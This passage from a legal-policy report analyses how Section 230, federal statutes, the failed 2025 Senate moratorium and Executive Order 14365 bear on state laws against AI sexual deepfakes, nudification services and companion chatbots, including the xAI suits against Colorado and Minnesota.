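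xAI replied that the ban depends on content, because nobody can tell whether a tool violates it without looking at the resulting picture. It also objected that the law makes no exception for images of political, artistic or medical value, or for adults who consent, and that it penalizes companies that forbid nudification and try to prevent it. By xAI's calculation, a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot.

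Much depends on how broadly the ban applies. xAI gave the example of a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state answered that the ban exempts parody because it covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. But the state also said that such an image would be acceptable if the user made it without an automatic tool, which implies that an AI-generated version might not be.

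The state also read the ban as covering cases where the tool puts a fully clothed person in a speedo. That reading would include some of the swimwear edits from the Grok episode, which the wording seemed to leave out. It would protect more victims but also strengthen xAI's claim that the law is overbroad.

Laws on companion chatbots would face the same tests, but the results would differ by duty. In its analysis of the KIDS Act, the Congressional Research Service noted that courts may apply a lenient standard when a law requires a company to disclose plain facts about its product. California's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI fits that description fairly well. A rule that keeps sexual material from minors restricts content, but the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites gives states some support.

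### Section 230 and state duties on platforms

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", which usually means its users' posts. The statute exempts federal obscenity and child-exploitation laws and "any other Federal criminal statute", but has no equivalent exception for state criminal law. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under an inconsistent one. This express preemption is already in force and has no exception for state child-safety laws.

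Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so the Justice Department can prosecute a platform that knowingly distributes CSAM. A similar state charge will probably fail if it depends on treating the platform as the publisher of a user's image. In 2018 Congress created a narrow exception for some state prosecutions over sex trafficking, but it does not cover sexual deepfakes. Section 230 does not protect users for images they make and post themselves, so the many state laws aimed at individuals are largely unaffected by it.

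State laws that require platforms to remove content are much more exposed to federal preemption. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report (Washington Examiner, *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). In August 2025 Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 preempted the whole law (Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025). The challengers included platforms, content creators and a satire site (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

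A Minnesota judge reached a different result on that state's election deepfake law. She dismissed X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not address the company's First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The two rulings are hard to compare because California's law required platforms to remove other people's posts, while Minnesota's made it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake.

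Florida's Brooke's Law resembles the California statute more closely, since it also makes platforms remove other people's posts by a deadline. Florida could argue that it is penalizing a platform's failure to run a complaints process, not its decision to publish. That argument is difficult because the process exists to make the platform delete particular posts, and deciding what to delete is a normal part of publishing. The California ruling does not bind a Florida court, but a platform could cite it. Utah's removal duty has the same weakness.

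### When the company's own model makes the image

It is much less clear that Section 230 covers a company whose own AI model produces the image. Its protection applies only to information that somebody else provides. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company and a user can both be providers of the same image.

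Courts have denied Section 230 immunity to companies that contribute materially to what is illegal about a post. When a user uploads a photo of a clothed person to a nude deepfake tool, the model adds the naked body that makes the result unlawful. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

The companies' best argument is that a general image generator is a neutral tool that carries out its user's instructions, as a word processor does. A company could add that it forbids nudification and blocks the requests it detects. The argument is more plausible for a general chatbot than for a service built to undress people in photos.

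xAI did not raise Section 230 against Minnesota's ban, but the state's brief shows how awkward the issue could become. To show that Grok Imagine is not speech, Minnesota argued that it only helps users create content. It quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), in which a federal appeals court distinguished tools that facilitate other people's content from content itself. *Dyroff* was a Section 230 case, and the company won. If a court accepted that xAI merely supplies a tool and its users create the images, xAI could use the same finding to claim the shield.

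Victims' lawsuits may settle sooner whether Section 230 protects companies whose AI tools generate sexual deepfakes. By August 2026, five children had brought a class action against xAI in California, and two families had sued it in Arkansas, over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from photos of minors. If Section 230 protects xAI in such cases, it would also threaten state laws that let victims sue nudification services. If it does not, states will have much more room to regulate the companies that make the images than the platforms that host them.

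### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Besides its 48-hour removal duty for platforms, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime for an individual to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The law covers both real images and "digital forgeries" made with AI or other technology.

If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to cause psychological, reputational or financial harm, or that the publication caused such harm. The requirements are easier to meet when the victim is a minor, and the maximum prison term for publishing is three years instead of two. The crimes cover only publication and threats, so making a nudified image and keeping it is not a crime under the act. The act also does not ban nudification services.

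The removal duty applies to public websites, online services and apps that mainly host user content or regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Because the duty is federal, Section 230's clause on inconsistent state laws does not affect it. If a court struck down Florida's removal law, platforms there would still have to remove the same images within 48 hours. Florida could no longer enforce removal itself and would have to rely on the Federal Trade Commission.

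The duty is just over six months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Minnesota argued in August that existing laws, including this one, were plainly failing. It cited xAI's own figures for 2026, including more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 50,000 suspended accounts. But those figures come from a complaint xAI filed in late July, about ten weeks after the duty took effect. They also count abuse of an image generator, while a removal duty applies only after someone has posted an image.

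The act has no clause that expressly overrides state law. States can enforce their own criminal laws against the same conduct, since state and federal prosecutors may both bring charges for it. A platform can also meet both the federal and Florida deadlines, because both are 48 hours. A state that set a shorter deadline might face the argument that Congress chose 48 hours deliberately, just as regulators in the airbag case deliberately gave carmakers options. That argument looks weak without some sign that Congress meant to bar shorter deadlines.

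The TAKE IT DOWN Act can still weaken a state law that it does not preempt. Under strict scrutiny, a court asks whether the state could have achieved its aim with a less restrictive law, and xAI named the act as one such alternative to Minnesota's ban. Minnesota answered that the harm begins when the tool makes the image, before anyone posts it, so relying on removal does not stop the harm at its source. This is a strong reply for images that never reach a platform, or that spread before the victim finds them.

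### The DEFIANCE Act

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue when someone discloses real intimate images of them without their consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to digital forgeries. Damages would start at $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote in 2024 and again in January 2026. If the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the Senate will have to pass it a third time.

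## The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025

Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in mid-2025, after House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. Over the next six weeks, senators rewrote the moratorium several times, partly to satisfy budget rules and partly to win over colleagues who wanted to protect state laws on children and artists. No version convinced child-safety groups that those laws would survive.

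### What the House passed

The moratorium would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during the ban, which would have lasted until 2035. The rest of the section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. The text appears in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

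The definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification, recommendation or similar output and materially influenced or replaced a human decision. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo on the Senate version, that the definition could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and utility rates.

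One of the two exceptions in the House text covered any provision of state law "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. Tech Policy Press reported that the House Rules Committee added this exception shortly before the floor vote. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The other exception was for laws that met three conditions. The law's main purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to adopt. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling or liability, unless they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable systems without AI the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

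Because the drafters joined these conditions with "and", a state fraud law would have qualified, on a literal reading, only if its main purpose was to help AI spread, and no fraud law has that purpose. A state could have answered that fraud law does not regulate AI and so needed no exception. Senate drafters later restructured the exception so that a generally applicable law could qualify without promoting AI.

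Neither exception mentioned children, as Pfefferkorn noted, so state laws on sexual images would have depended mostly on the exception for criminal penalties. That exception would have protected North Dakota's law making it a felony to possess AI-generated CSAM, and similar criminal laws elsewhere, but not rules enforced through civil fines or private lawsuits, such as those later adopted by Minnesota for nudification services and by California for companion chatbots. Victims' lawsuits would have been in doubt even where the same act was a crime. The exception would also have encouraged states to make violations of AI rules a crime, since doing so could have kept the rules in force.

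### Why the Senate turned the ban into a funding condition

Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they do not affect the budget, or if their budget effect is merely incidental to a policy aim. A flat ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken that rule, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

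Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet connections. His version added $500 million to the program and made a pause on AI regulation a condition of the money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided on June 21 that the provision could stay in the bill, according to CFO Dive.

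A funding condition binds only the states that accept the money. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, so a state that valued its AI laws could have turned it down at little cost. The senators then disputed whether the existing $42.45 billion was also at stake, in which case few states could have afforded to refuse.

Cruz said that the pause was voluntary and applied only to the new money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, disagreed. The June 25 draft attached the pause to amounts available "under this section", and that section was the statute that created the whole program. Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had been due $317 million but had not yet committed it to broadband builders. On her reading, Utah could not commit that money until it certified compliance with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new money. Commerce Secretary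 Howard Lutnick strengthened the critics' case by posting that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional grant could not do.

On June 26 the parliamentarian advised Cruz to rewrite the provision, and a new draft the next day fixed most of this problem, according to the Center for American Progress. The last version, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, tied the pause to the new money. It still let the Commerce Department take back grant funds from a state that accepted some of the new money and then broke the pause, without clearly limiting this power to the new money. A state might therefore have risked a much larger broadband grant for a small share of the $500 million.

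Another objection, made by Arnold and Bullock (2025) in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, was that the draft broke the Byrd rule by giving AI companies a right they could enforce against states. The draft prohibited participating states from enforcing AI laws and did not make the loss of funds the only penalty. Courts have let companies sue under similar wording in the airline statute, so an AI company could probably have asked a federal court to stop a state from enforcing its law, or used the moratorium as a defense when the state sued. Arnold and Bullock argued that a right belonging to outside companies cannot be a necessary condition of a grant to a state. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on the point.

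### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

The strongest Republican critics of Cruz's moratorium included Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a revised text.

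| | House text, May 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn text, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Five years |
| States bound | All | Those that received part of the new $500 million |
| Laws with criminal penalties | Exempt | No separate exemption |
| Generally applicable laws | Had to treat AI like comparable systems and, read literally, promote its adoption | Exempt if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
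| Child-safety, CSAM and likeness laws | Not mentioned | Named as examples of generally applicable laws |

The moratorium exempted a generally applicable law only if the law could address AI without placing an undue or disproportionate burden on it. This condition also applied to the laws that the drafters listed as examples, which covered child online safety, CSAM, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

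Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the burden condition probably undid the exemption. The comma between the condition and the list before it suggests that the condition applies to every item, not only the last one, common law. Common law is also the item least likely to single out AI. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on them is close to disproportionate by definition. The same would apply to a ban on nudification services. A CSAM statute that treats photographs and AI images alike would have had a better chance of exemption.

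The compromise was also worse than the House bill for state crimes involving sexual deepfakes, because it had no exception for criminal penalties. Without that exception, prosecutors would have had to defend their statutes under the burden test. In *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell named criminal laws on nonconsensual intimate images among those at risk. She also named laws that make chatbots identify themselves, since these apply only to AI.

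Cantwell and a coalition of more than 130 groups said that states would have to prove their laws met the test. The text did not assign the burden of proof, so courts would have had to settle that as well. The coalition's worry was still reasonable, because a vague standard favors whoever can afford to litigate it, and a company could have used it to delay enforcement for much of the five years.

Some objections to the moratorium went further than its text supports. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *AI Moratorium Compromise Could Invalidate TX Age Verification Law Affirmed by SCOTUS* (2025) warned that the moratorium could apply to Texas's law requiring age checks on pornography sites, because a site might use AI to verify ages. But the law accepts any commercially reasonable method, and a site's choice to use AI does not obviously make the law a regulation of AI.

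Cruz's office had maintained that the moratorium would not affect laws that don't single out a technology, such as consumer protection law, according to Axios (2025). *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argued similarly in support of the compromise that generally applicable laws were already exempt and that the new list only made this clearer. It accused opponents of inventing loopholes and predicted that states would instead disguise AI rules as general laws to escape the pause.

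If the burden condition was not meant to narrow the exemption, that reply left its purpose unexplained. The reply also supported the critics on the point that mattered most to child-safety groups, because if the list only clarified an exemption for general laws, it did not help a child-safety law written specifically for AI.

### Blackburn's withdrawal and the 99–1 vote

The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn's office told Axios (2025) that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed what she called preemptive legislation of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. Her objection therefore left room for preemption once federal protections existed.

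Child-safety groups had put heavy pressure on Blackburn and other senators. Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group, worked with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance to organize a letter from 140 organizations. Blackburn publicized the letter, pointing to the millions of high school students who said they knew a classmate targeted with AI-generated sexual images. After the compromise came out, Common Sense Media (2025) said the senators had written it without the group's input and urged them to reject it. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, called the exemptions "meaningless" because of the burden condition. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, warned senators that it would count the amendment in its ratings of their voting records.

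State officials from both parties also lobbied against the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. Republican attorneys general and state legislators opposed it too. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

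Some technology executives argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

On the night of June 30, Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted their amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 just after noon.

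The moratorium had more support among senators than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove it after withdrawing his own compromise, which he said could have "passed easily" had Blackburn not backed out. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and opposed the provision, said it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. Before the deal collapsed, opponents needed four Republican votes if every Democrat joined them, and four Republican senators were already among the provision's leading critics. Senators were probably closely divided, and most supporters seem to have given up once the outcome was clear.

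Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the defeat, naming China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others. He did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to act on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had passed laws.

### The defense bill attempt

Supporters tried again in the autumn, using the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that Congress treats as must-pass. On November 18, Trump called on Congress to create "one Federal Standard" and suggested putting it in the defense bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push with support from Republican congressional leaders. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz favored a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

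The Byrd rule did not apply to the defense bill, so supporters no longer had to present the ban as a condition on spending, as they had in the budget bill. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which Republicans could not reach without Democrats. It also had to get through the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, where members resisted adding an AI provision. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the White House was looking for a version that preserved states' rights, but that the two sides were "kind of dug in".

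Supporters never published a text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Some circulating proposals paired preemption with narrow federal standards, which would have addressed part of Blackburn's complaint about the summer version. But without a public draft, child-safety groups could not examine any exemption, and after June they had little reason to trust a promise of one.

On November 25, the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general, representing 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They urged Congress to reject any moratorium and defended state laws, including those against AI-generated explicit material and deepfakes. The signers included Republicans from states such as Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. More than 270 state lawmakers made a similar appeal, according to JURIST's *Attorneys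 general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation also opposed a new moratorium. In *NCOSE Urges Trump Administration Not to Enact AI Moratorium*, its executive director, Haley McNamara, argued that general child-protection laws were not enough because "AI-specific dangers require AI-specific rules". The June exemption had left AI-specific laws the most exposed.

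On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that Republicans were looking at other options. The Senate gave the bill final approval on December 17, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). By then Trump had signed an executive order on state AI laws.

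## The December 2025 executive order and its tools

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Republican leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. In the first section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objects to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and singles out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which he suggests may force AI models to produce false results. The second section states the policy in one sentence, calling for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The next six sections assign work to federal officials, most of it with deadlines.

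| Section | Task | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | None known |
| 5(a) | Notice on withholding broadband money from listed states | March 11, 2026 | None known |
| 5(b) | Review of other federal grants | None | None known |
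| 6 | Proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list appears | None known |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July, not known to be final |
| 8 | Recommendation to Congress | None | White House framework, March 2026 |

Two of these tools cannot work without the Commerce Department's list. The broadband penalty applies only to states on the list, and the timeline for the disclosure standard begins only when the department publishes it. It is unclear whether the department ever did. Almost a year after the order, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws and did not mention the department's list.

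### The task force and its legal grounds

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Justice Department created it in a January 9 memo, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The order allows challenges on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

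That last phrase gives the department no new legal power, and federal courts hear only concrete disputes. The department must therefore show that a state law injures the United States, or join a lawsuit that an affected company has filed.

The interstate commerce ground rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that trade even where Congress has passed no law. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws impose such a burden.

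Bullock thinks the argument would probably fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court indicated that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors in-state businesses, which the best-known state AI laws do not do. Critics of those laws prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But *Pike* concerned an Arizona requirement that growers pack their cantaloupes in the state, and the Court distinguished it from safety legislation. A state has a far stronger reason to ban nude images of children than to promote its cantaloupes.

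The simpler problem with the preemption ground is that there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock also pointed out that a company facing heavy costs under a plausibly preempted law could sue without the department's help, and knew of no such suit against the most notable state AI laws. Bullock expected the task force to find few promising cases.

### The list and the grants

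Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish its list. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Neither category excludes child-safety laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) could not tell whether the department would list California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, or New York's similar law on AI companions.

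Listing a law would not invalidate it, and the state could go on enforcing it. The pressure on the state would come from lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

Section 5(a) targets "non-deployment" funds in the BEAD broadband program, which senators had also tried to use in their moratorium. States planned to spend these funds on something other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion, about half of the program. Unlike the Senate's final text, the order threatens money that Congress has already allocated.

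Congress set the formula for dividing BEAD money and did not clearly authorize the Commerce Department to withhold it over unrelated state laws. The order tries to connect the two by describing fragmented AI regulation as a threat to broadband projects. Bullock finds this implausible, since a law requiring AI companies to be more transparent would hardly stop an internet provider from laying cable.

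States could still have trouble winning in court. The BEAD statute exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging arbitrary agency action. It also requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that these limits don't apply when an agency exceeds its legal authority, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances.

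Section 5(b) is broader and directs every agency to review its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives to state and local governments. An agency could require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the grant. The section applies to any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, so agencies do not have to wait for the Commerce Department's list.

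The president, like Congress, cannot order a state legislature not to pass a law. Section 5(b) instead offers states a trade they may refuse, so the main legal question is what conditions the federal government may attach to its spending. In the Rhode Island case about immigration conditions on transportation grants, the court found the conditions arbitrary and capricious, in addition to rejecting them on constitutional and statutory grounds. States would probably make all three arguments against AI conditions. Their chances would vary by grant, because Congress gave agencies much more discretion over some programs than others.

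Bullock nevertheless considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because the threat alone may deter some states. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, writing during the 2025 moratorium fight, observed that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can do without it. Utah, which has its own removal law for intimate images, is much more exposed to this threat than California.

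### The communications and trade commissions

Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require transparency from developers of the most advanced models. But the FCC's governing statute covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to claim new powers under old statutes. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, concluded that using the statute this way would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

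Even a valid disclosure standard would probably not preempt most state laws on sexual images, because those laws prohibit conduct and do not require reports about models. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would be somewhat closer to the standard's subject.

Section 7 of the order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released a proposal on July 1, 2026, about 16 weeks late, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The official version, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), appeared on July 7, and the public had until July 31 to comment.

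The proposal rests on the premise that AI companies have led customers to expect accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Ordinary errors do not count, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing the other goal "repeatedly, clearly, and conspicuously", according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Complying with a state law would not excuse a failure to disclose. The FTC argues that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

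This is a conflict preemption argument, and the option to disclose weakens it, because a company could obey both laws by telling users how a state law had changed its model's answers. The FTC's best reply would be that such state laws obstruct the purpose of the federal one by pushing companies toward changes that are hard to disclose fully, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests. Bullock could find no earlier case in which the FTC had used its deception rule to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law, and doubted that a policy statement could preempt anything by itself. The digital rights group EFF (2026), together with Public Knowledge and FIGHT, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and violates the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate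 enough.

The phrase "truthful outputs" could technically cover some child-safety laws. Pfefferkorn gave the example of a law barring chatbots from giving minors accurate information about suicide methods. Under the FTC's theory, though, a chatbot company could solve the problem by announcing that it withholds such information from minors. Laws against sexual deepfakes are even less vulnerable to preemption, because a nudified photo is already false and a ban on making one does not alter a truthful output.

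### The exemption for child safety

Under section 8, two White House advisers are to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 8(b) provides that the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" "child safety protections", AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 did not mention child safety.

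The exemption for child-safety laws applies only to "the legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)". Sections 3, 4, 5 and 7 contain no similar exemption, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, the Commerce Department from listing one, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. A state could not rely on the exemption in court because, under section 9, the order creates no enforceable rights.

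The exemption covers only laws that are "otherwise lawful", so it doesn't protect a state law from a First Amendment or Section 230 challenge. It also doesn't mention sexual deepfakes. A state law that protects adults from fake nudes isn't obviously a child-safety protection, and a law that covers people of all ages might or might not qualify.

Pfefferkorn agreed that the exemption formally covers only section 8, but predicted that officials would treat it as a guide to the whole order. She gave four reasons:

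- State laws on AI-generated CSAM mostly punish users and cost AI companies little, so they do not conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy. Federal law already prohibits much of the same conduct.
- Suing states over child-protection laws would look terrible politically, especially while the public was preoccupied with the Epstein files.
- Dozens of states have such laws, and a small federal staff would have to concentrate on broader laws like those of Colorado and California.
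- The drafters chose the wide phrase "child safety protections", which suggests that they meant to cover chatbots and other online-safety subjects as well as CSAM.

She therefore expected that states could pass new laws on chatbots and children without fear of punishment under the order. Her argument depends on officials' incentives, since the order's text does not require this.

Bullock was more cautious. The exemption showed what the administration preferred, but "child safety" is a broad and poorly defined category. States could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety laws, so the administration might find it neither practical nor attractive to leave all such laws alone. The laws the Justice Department has opposed in court are a first test of the two predictions.

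### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's SB 24-205 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

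The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It used neither of the two specific grounds in section 3. The department objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, which in its view compelled them to discriminate. It also objected that the law exempted some kinds of discrimination meant to advance "diversity", as it explained when it announced the move.

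On April 27, a federal magistrate judge issued a temporary restraining order that stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI law, according to an unsigned tracker page, *Colorado's Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling*. Such an order preserves the status quo without settling whether a law is constitutional. Colorado then replaced the law, and had already repealed the original when the FTC criticized it in July, according to Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC also objected to the new version because companies might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

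No court is known to have ruled on the department's equal protection claim, so the episode is weak evidence that the task force can win. The lawsuit may still have added to the pressure on Colorado to rewrite a law that its governor had criticized. Neither version of the law concerned children or sexual images.

### The Minnesota lawsuit

The department's second known filing did concern sexual images. On August 18, 2026, it submitted a statement of interest in xAI's First Amendment challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification services. Such a statement gives the court the federal government's views without making the government a party. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, although headlines described the filing as support for xAI.

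Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that the Justice Department argued that federal laws already address many of the same harms as Minnesota's ban, but more narrowly. The department's example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule. This supports xAI's First Amendment argument that the act is a less restrictive alternative to the ban, but it isn't an argument for preemption.

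The filing also warned states against "excessive measures" that could weaken American security. It said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", a phrase that also appears in section 1 of the order. The department was evidently applying the order's general policy to a law against fake nudes.

Judge Frank's September ruling left the constitutional question open, so it gives little indication of how strong the department's argument is. The appeals court halted the ban on October 2 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is impossible to tell whether the federal filing influenced the decision.

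Minnesota has also asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI has no standing to assert other people's rights and that a law focused on child and revenge pornography is constitutional, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). If the state won on standing, the federal government could not continue the case alone because it never joined as a party.

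The department is known to have taken part in only these two cases against state AI laws, both started by xAI. In November 2026 it also created a task force on AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Despite the similar name, its job is to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement, not to challenge state laws.

### How well Pfefferkorn's prediction has held up

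Pfefferkorn has so far been right about the laws she was surest of, since the department is not known to have challenged any state law that punishes people for making, keeping or sharing AI-generated CSAM. Her predictions about the list and the broadband money remain untested because neither the list nor the funding notice is known to exist.

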